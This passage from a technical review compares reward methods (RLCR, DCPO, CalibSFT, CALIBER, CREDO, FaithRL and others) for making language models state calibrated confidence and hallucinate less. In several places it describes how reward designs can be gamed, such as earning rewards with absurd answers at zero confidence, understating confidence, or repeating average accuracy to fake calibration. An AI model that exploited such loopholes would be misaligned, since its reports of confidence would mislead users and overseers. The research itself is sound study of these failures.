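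| Lost context | False accounts of earlier replies, but not of the current one | Earlier chains of thought kept in the conversation |
| Unrewarded honesty | Fewer or less predictable admissions of failure at the same accuracy | A reward for accurate reports of failure |

Researchers could separate the effects of noise and unchecked steps by training copies of one base model on the same questions, varying only the number of responses per question and whether the reward checks each statement. Going from 8 responses to 128 would cut the noise in each update to about a quarter without changing what earns a reward. If this made false statements rarer, noise would be at least part of the cause. If they became rarer only when the reward checked each statement, the cause would be the unchecked steps. Another group of copies could receive the rewards for supported statements at random, as in Bottman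 and Oblomkov's lottery, to rule out an effect of the extra rewards themselves.

Each version would need many runs. The range that Feng and colleagues found suggests that the share of failures a model admits varies between runs with a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points. With one run per version, the standard error of the difference between two versions would be about 24 points, so variation between runs could hide even a large effect. With 20 runs of each, the standard error would be about 5 points. Probes trained before reinforcement learning and then held fixed, along with new probes trained afterwards, could help show whether a rise in false statements came with a loss of internal information or only a change in what the models wrote.

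## Does changing the reward make models better calibrated?

When researchers also reward models for stating their confidence accurately, the stated confidence comes much closer to the models' accuracy, though they usually get slightly fewer answers right. The improvement is largest on the kind of question used in training, and models often stay badly overconfident about obscure facts.

These experiments also test the incentive explanation. If models overstate their confidence because ordinary RLVR doesn't discourage it, then a reward that does should reduce the overconfidence. A failure would be strong evidence against the explanation, but a success is weaker evidence for it, because a new reward can also teach a model something it never did before. For example, adding unanswerable problems to training raised refusals far above their original level.

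### Paying for an honest number

The best-known method is reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), which Damani and colleagues introduced in July 2025. The model reasons, answers, writes an analysis of what might be wrong, and then states a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. If $a$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = a - (q - a)^2.$$

The first term is the ordinary RLVR reward. The second subtracts the squared gap between confidence and outcome, as in the Brier score. At 90% confidence, a right answer scores 0.99 and a wrong answer scores -0.81. A wrong answer at 10% confidence scores -0.01.

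Now suppose that an answer has a chance $p$ of being right. Its average reward is

$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The last term is zero when $q = p$ and lowers the reward otherwise, so a model earns the most on average, $p^2$, by stating its actual chance of being correct. Greater accuracy still increases the reward, because $p^2$ rises with $p$. If $p$ is 0.4, a model that states 40% confidence earns 0.16 on average, and one that states 100% earns 0.16 − 0.36 = −0.2. Under plain RLVR, both would earn 0.4.

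RLCR favours guesses that come with a warning over silence. An answer with a stated confidence of 0 earns 0 whether it is right or wrong, while a guess that reports its actual chance $p$ of being right earns $p^2$ on average, which is more than 0. By Kim and colleagues' definition, guesses with such a warning aren't hallucinations. RLCR also keeps the pressure towards a single answer. In the earlier example with three candidates that had chances of 50%, 30% and 20%, a model that reports these chances accurately earns an average of 0.25 by giving the favourite and 0.09 or 0.04 by giving one of the others. However, RLCR does reward the model for stating that the favourite has only a 50% chance of being right.

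Not every measure of calibration would work in place of the squared gap. The logarithmic score, which is standard in statistics, also rewards honest probabilities, and it would give

$$R = a + a\ln q + (1-a)\ln(1-q).$$

An honest answer with a 30% chance of being right then earns 0.3 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.7 ln 0.7, or about −0.31. A model that writes something absurd and states 0% confidence earns 0, which is more than an honest answer earns unless its chance of being right exceeds about 65%. A larger reward for right answers would shrink that range, but no finite reward removes it, because the logarithmic penalty for a confident error has no upper limit. Damani and colleagues prove that with the squared gap, which never exceeds 1, a reward of 1 for being right is enough to remove it. They warn that some earlier methods rewarded only calibration, so a model could get a perfect score with answers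 it knew to be wrong.

### What RLCR changed

The team trained copies of the Qwen2.5-7B base model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, one with RLVR and another with RLCR. Each question came with eight paragraphs, and for two thirds of the questions the team had removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer. For comparison, the team also trained a separate 7-billion-parameter classifier to predict whether the RLVR copy's answers were right. The six other tests cover trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

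| | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy on six other tests | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLVR with classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR nearly eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA while lowering accuracy by less than a percentage point. On other datasets it halved the error, but confidence and accuracy still differed by an average of 21 percentage points.

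Plain RLVR lowered ECE on its own task and raised it on the others. A rise in confidence can explain both results. If the base model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was about 93% on both HotpotQA and the other tests, and RLVR raised it to about 100% on both. Accuracy rose by 23 points on HotpotQA, which narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy, but it hardly moved on the other tests, so the gap widened there. RLVR's AUROC was 0.50 on both HotpotQA and the other tests, so the lower ECE on HotpotQA doesn't reflect a better ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

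The RLVR and RLCR models differed in more than their reward. The RLVR model never practised stating a confidence and didn't write an analysis of its doubts. To separate the effect of the analysis from that of the reward, the team ran the RLVR model with RLCR's instructions and the RLCR model without the analysis.

| ECE | HotpotQA | Six other tests |
|---|---|---|
| RLVR | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| RLVR, with analysis | 0.34 | 0.39 |
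| RLCR, without analysis | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| RLCR | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The reward accounted for most of the improvement. Asking for an analysis helped both models a little but more than doubled the length of their responses on HotpotQA.

A second experiment, on 15,000 mathematics problems, had similar results. RLVR lowered ECE from 0.39 to 0.26 on mathematics but raised it from 0.45 to 0.49 on other subjects. RLCR lowered it to 0.10 on mathematics and 0.25 on other subjects. A brief round of supervised fine-tuning on analyses written by DeepSeek-R1, before RLCR, improved calibration further, but accuracy on the other subjects fell from 50.9% to 43.8%.

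RLCR's confidences were also more coherent. If a question has only one right answer, a model's confidence in the different answers it gives over repeated attempts shouldn't add up to more than 100%, as it would if the model stated 70% confidence in each of two answers. The totals clustered around 100% on HotpotQA but often exceeded it on unfamiliar tests.

### Five reruns

Five other teams have trained models with RLCR to compare it with their own methods. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* and *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) report results for Qwen3-8B. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) used two models from Cohere, and *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) used three open models. The table covers tests similar to the training data, which were mathematics problems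 in every case but the first.

| Team | Model | Accuracy, RLVR → RLCR | ECE, RLVR → RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues (HotpotQA) | Qwen2.5-7B | 63.0% → 62.1% | 0.37 → 0.03 |
| Damani and colleagues (mathematics) | Qwen2.5-7B | 72.9% → 72.7% | 0.26 → 0.10 |
| *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* | Qwen3-8B | 57.4% → 56.5% | 0.37 → 0.14 |
| *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* | Qwen3-8B | 70.6% → 68.2% | 0.20 → 0.16 |
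| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 64.2% → 65.3% | 0.32 → 0.14 |
| Finlay and colleagues | Cohere 7B | 78.9% → 78.6% | 0.21 → 0.09 |
| Finlay and colleagues | Cohere 30B | 83.3% → 82.6% | 0.16 → 0.03 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% → 54.8% | 0.40 → 0.22 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen3-8B | 66.6% → 66.0% | 0.32 → 0.16 |
| Lee and Lee | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 59.5% → 52.1% | 0.35 → 0.29 |

RLCR lowered ECE in all ten comparisons. It also lowered accuracy in nine of them, usually by less than 2.5 points but by 7.4 for the distilled Llama model, whose ECE fell by only 0.06.

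The effect of plain RLVR varied more. Lee and Lee again found that it lowered ECE on mathematics and raised it elsewhere, although for Qwen2.5-7B the rise was only from 0.49 to 0.50. For the larger Cohere model, ECE rose even on mathematics, from 0.14 to 0.16, while accuracy improved by 8 points. If that model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence rose from about 89% to nearly 100%. By the same calculation, average confidence in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* stayed at about 91%. This variation resembles the drift Feng and colleagues saw in behaviour their reward did not specify.

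### Do honesty and accuracy conflict?

Damani and colleagues proved that the policy with the highest reward under RLCR is as accurate as possible and perfectly calibrated. In March 2026, *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* claimed that training for accuracy conflicts with training for calibration. Both claims can be true, though they sound incompatible.

Accuracy and calibration conflict when a model is overconfident on average but its more confident responses are right more often. Training for accuracy makes those responses more common, which raises average confidence. Training that lowers average confidence makes them rarer, which reduces accuracy.

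Suppose that half of a model's responses to a question are careful, with 95% confidence and 60% accuracy, and the other half are hasty, with 60% confidence and 40% accuracy. Overall, the model is 77.5% confident and 50% accurate. If it wrote only hasty responses, its overconfidence would fall from 27.5 points to 20, but its accuracy would fall to 40%. If it instead kept the same mixture and stated 60% confidence in careful responses and 40% in hasty ones, it would be perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy. The theorem describes this end state, whereas the claimed conflict is about the direction of a single step that improves calibration by changing the mixture.

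The argument also doesn't apply directly to RLCR, because it assumes a calibration objective that compares a model's average confidence on a question with its average accuracy. RLCR instead scores each response against its own outcome. In the example, careful responses earn 0.24 on average under RLCR and hasty ones 0.12, so the reward favours the more accurate responses even before the model has corrected its stated confidence.

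RLCR may weaken the pressure for accuracy in a different way. At a stated confidence of $q$, a right answer earns $1-(1-q)^2$ and a wrong one earns $-q^2$, a difference of $2q$. A right answer therefore earns 1.8 points more than a wrong one when the model states 90% confidence, but only 0.2 points more when it states 10%. On hard problems, where honest confidence is low, a model has less to gain from finding the answer.

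The results in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* fit this explanation. Compared with a GRPO model that also had to state its confidence, the RLCR model scored 1.6 to 3.0 points higher on the three easier mathematics tests, but 4.2 points lower on AIME 2025 and 7.2 points lower on AIME 2024, the two hardest. Each AIME test has only 30 problems, so chance could explain the pattern. Dividing rewards by their standard deviation, as GRPO normally does, would also cancel the effect whenever all responses to a question state the same confidence.

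Some of the apparent drop in accuracy from calibration training may come from requiring the model to state its confidence. Average accuracy was 60.4% for GRPO when the model only had to answer, 57.4% when it also had to state its confidence, and 56.5% for RLCR.

The paper's remedy is Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), which uses two rewards. One depends only on correctness and updates the reasoning and answer tokens. The other updates the tokens that state the model's confidence, and it depends on how close that confidence is to a target. The target is a weighted average of the response's own outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the share of right answers among all eight responses to the question. If three of the eight are right and the two parts have equal weight, the target is about 0.69 for a right response and 0.19 for a wrong one. Including the group's success rate makes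 the target less noisy than the outcome alone.

DCPO averaged 60.8% accuracy on the five mathematics tests with an ECE of 0.128, slightly better than RLCR's 0.139. Removing the separation between the two rewards lowered accuracy to 57.3% and raised ECE to 0.258. This is the best evidence that combining the rewards does some harm.

But DCPO's confidence reward depends on the absolute gap between the model's stated confidence and the target, which doesn't reward honest probabilities. If a model can't tell which three of its eight responses are right, its honest confidence in each is 37.5%, but it would get a higher reward by stating 19%, the target for the five wrong responses. The paper's proof that the best policy is calibrated assumes a score without this flaw.

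*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* reran DCPO with three random seeds and got a less favourable result. DCPO had the highest accuracy of the older methods on mathematics, at 72.2%, but its ECE of 0.217 was worse than plain GRPO's 0.199 and RLCR's 0.159. DCPO's separation seems to protect accuracy more reliably than it improves calibration.

### Why the best policy can be hard to find

A model can only learn from confidence values that it states during training. Wang and colleagues found that, before any reinforcement learning, three open models stated less than 50% confidence in fewer than 5% of their responses. The models also stated high confidence in wrong answers.

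Suppose a model gets a certain kind of question right 40% of the time, but states 95% confidence in 999 responses out of 1,000 and 40% in the remaining one. Stating 40% would improve its average calibration score by 0.30. But, as in the three-candidate example, the push towards any choice is proportional to how often the model already makes it, so the push towards stating 40% is only about 0.0003. It would be about 160 times as strong if the model stated 40% in a fifth of its responses. At the original rate of one in 1,000, with eight responses per question, fewer than one question in a hundred would produce a response that states 40%.

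When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B by RLCR, its ECE fell but its AUROC didn't rise. They concluded that the model was switching among a few frequently used confidence scores to match its average confidence to its accuracy, without learning which answers were more likely to be correct. The trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

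### Three ways to improve on RLCR

Later methods address this difficulty in different ways. Before reinforcement learning begins, CalibSFT changes the confidence values a model tends to state. CALIBER changes when the model states its confidence, and CREDO reads the confidence from the network instead of the text.

| ECE, RLCR → newer method | Similar to training | Other tests |
|---|---|---|
| CalibSFT, then RLCR (Qwen3-8B) | 0.145 → 0.086 | 0.312 → 0.182 |
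| CALIBER (Cohere 7B) | 0.092 → 0.028 | 0.285 → 0.157 |
| CALIBER (Cohere 30B) | 0.029 → 0.022 | 0.237 → 0.178 |
| CREDO (Qwen3-8B) | 0.167 → 0.094 | 0.170 → 0.117 |

Each row compares a method with its own team's rerun of RLCR, so readers can't use the table to rank the three methods. The other tests range from SimpleQA for CALIBER to mathematics for CREDO, which was trained on code in that comparison.

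In CalibSFT, Wang and colleagues draw 50 responses to each training question and replace the confidence stated in each response with the average of the question's success rate and the response's outcome (100% if right, 0% if wrong). If 20 of the 50 are right, the stated confidence becomes 70% in the right responses and 20% in the wrong ones. They then fine-tune the model on an equal number of responses for each confidence value, so that it already uses the full range when reinforcement learning starts. The model learns the stated confidence from all the responses but the reasoning only from the right ones.

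CalibSFT improved calibration for all five confidence-training methods it was tested with, and RLCR's accuracy on mathematics rose from 65.3% to 67.2%. Without any reinforcement learning, CalibSFT gave an ECE of 0.142 on mathematics, about the same as RLCR, and 0.255 on other tests, better than RLCR. So a model can learn to state sensible confidence levels by imitation, without a new reward. But CalibSFT alone reached only 58.5% accuracy on mathematics, and its AUROC on the other tests was 0.61, down from the original model's 0.66.

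In **CALIBER**, Finlay and colleagues have the model give its confidence twice, before it reasons and after it answers. The first estimate can be based only on the question, so the reward compares it with the success rate across all the responses to that question. The second can also be based on the model's reasoning and answer, so the reward compares it with whether that answer was right.

All responses to a question share the same target for the early estimate, so the reward for that estimate varies little between them and the other rewards outweigh it. The team therefore trained the smaller model on the early estimate alone for 400 of its 500 steps.

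As a control, they swapped the two targets. On mathematics, the smaller model did just as well with the targets swapped, with an ECE of 0.024 against 0.028. On all three tests from other subjects, the matched targets gave both models a lower ECE. With the matched targets, reasoning raised the smaller model's confidence on those tests by an average of only 5 points for right answers and lowered it by only 3.6 for wrong ones. Most of the confidence estimate was therefore set before the model began to reason, which fits the finding in *Beyond Calibration* that most overconfidence precedes the reasoning.

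Finlay and colleagues also report a low ECE that means very little. When the larger model stated its confidence only before reasoning, its ECE on mathematics was 0.023, nearly the best of any method, but its AUROC was 0.51. The model had probably learned its average accuracy and repeated it for every question.

**CREDO.** *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* adds two special tokens to the vocabulary, one for high confidence and one for low. At the point where the model would state a number, its confidence is calculated as the "high" token's share of the two tokens' combined probability. If "high" has a probability of 6% and "low" 2%, the confidence is 75%. This number changes smoothly with the network's parameters, so it's possible to calculate how to adjust them to move it towards the target, without waiting for the model to produce a better number. CREDO also gives extra weight to responses whose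 outcome was surprising given the confidence.

In a single training run on mathematics, CREDO reached 75.3% accuracy and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094, compared with 71.7% and 0.174 for GRPO. Its confidence scores also took many more distinct values than RLCR's, so a program that withholds answers below some threshold could choose among 372 thresholds instead of 15. However, the confidence score doesn't appear in the model's answer, so users see it only if the developer displays it.

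In one control, the team left the reward unchanged and trained a model with ordinary GRPO. They added an output that learned to predict whether each answer was right but didn't affect how the model learned to answer. Its ECE was 0.106 and its AUROC 0.90, nearly as good as CREDO's 0.094 and 0.93, though accuracy was 5 points lower. Damani and colleagues' classifier also had a far lower ECE than the RLVR model's stated confidence. Ordinary RLVR evidently leaves enough information in the model to judge many of its answers, but the model's stated confidence doesn't reflect it because nothing in the training rewards that.

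Lee and Lee ask the model for one confidence in its reasoning and another in its answer. Their reward, RL-ARC, penalises a gap between the two when the answer is right, and high confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. It did better than RLCR on both accuracy and ECE for all three models. But the extra penalties encourage the model to understate its confidence. If each penalty has a weight of 1 and an answer has an even chance of being right, the model earns the most by stating 40% confidence in that answer. This would improve ECE on unfamiliar questions simply because models are usually overconfident on them.

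### Rewarding abstention and supported steps

The methods above reward accurate confidence estimates, but a developer may want the model to say "I don't know" instead of giving a guess marked 20%. TruthRL (2025) rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones, and scores abstention in between. In *FaithRL*, Gui, Li and colleagues (2026) compare TruthRL with their own method, which also checks each reasoning step.

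FaithRL sets its penalty from the model's record before training. If the model was right on a share $x_0$ of questions and hallucinated on a share $y_0$, then a right answer earns $y_0$, a hallucination costs $x_0$, and an unneeded refusal earns 0. On a question that the model knows to be answerable, a guess therefore pays only if

$$p > \frac{x_0}{x_0 + y_0}.$$

Before training, Llama-3.1-8B answered 54.1% of the questions in one test correctly and hallucinated on 32.8%, so its threshold would be about 62%. The threshold for Qwen2.5-7B, which hallucinated less, would be about 78%. The reward thus favors answering only when the model is more likely to be right than it was, on average, when it answered questions before training.

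The questions require facts from several documents, and some are unanswerable because a necessary document is missing. In the table, right answers include refusals of unanswerable questions. The last column for each model shows refusals of answerable questions, which are all the responses that are neither right answers nor hallucinations. All figures are averages over three tests.

| | Llama-3.1-8B: right | Hallucinated | Unneeded refusal | Qwen2.5-7B: right | Hallucinated | Unneeded refusal |
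|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 62.3% | 30.4% | 7.3% | 67.8% | 16.2% | 16.0% |
| GRPO | 80.7% | 16.1% | 3.2% | 82.8% | 14.4% | 2.8% |
| TruthRL | 81.2% | 13.1% | 5.7% | 82.2% | 9.3% | 8.5% |
| FaithRL | 84.3% | 9.8% | 5.9% | 82.4% | 7.3% | 10.3% |

Even GRPO reduced hallucination, because its reward here counted a refusal as correct when the question was unanswerable. With Qwen, FaithRL hallucinated half as often as GRPO, but the share of right answers stayed the same and unneeded refusals rose by 7.5 points. Nearly all of the improvement came from declining to answer more often, as expected from the incentive argument when wrong answers are penalized. With Llama, FaithRL also produced more right answers.

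FaithRL's other component uses a verifier model to check whether the required documents support each step. Training then reinforces only the supported steps in responses that do better than average, and discourages only the unsupported steps in those that do worse. Gui and colleagues tested the two components separately on Qwen. The penalty alone cut hallucination from 14.4% to 8.8% but lowered correctness by 3 points. The step check alone cut hallucination only to 12.0% and lowered correctness by 5 points. Using both cut hallucination to 7.3% with almost no loss of correctness.

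During training, the share of Qwen's reasoning steps that the documents supported rose from 51% to 82% with FaithRL but hardly changed with GRPO or TruthRL. Penalising wrong answers reduced guessing but did not make the reasoning better supported, so guessing and unsupported steps seem to be separate problems. FaithRL's check needs training data that identify the evidence for each question, which are rarely available for the open-ended questions people ask chatbots.

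Gui and colleagues also used confidence thresholds to decide when RLCR models should abstain. The Llama model still hallucinated on 39.1% of questions and the Qwen model on 28.5%, more than either had before training. RLCR rewards a low-confidence guess slightly more than a refusal, so only the threshold makes the model abstain, and a badly chosen threshold could let most of the guesses through. Evidently, a model that is well calibrated on one set of questions won't necessarily abstain sensibly on another.

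None of these papers reports a test on a frontier model. Most of the experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the largest model had 30 billion. On mathematics, RLCR alone reduced that model's ECE to 0.03, which left the newer methods little to improve. On SimpleQA, the same model answered about 5% of questions correctly. RLCR cut its ECE from 0.94 to 0.44, and no method Finlay and colleagues tried got it below 0.37.
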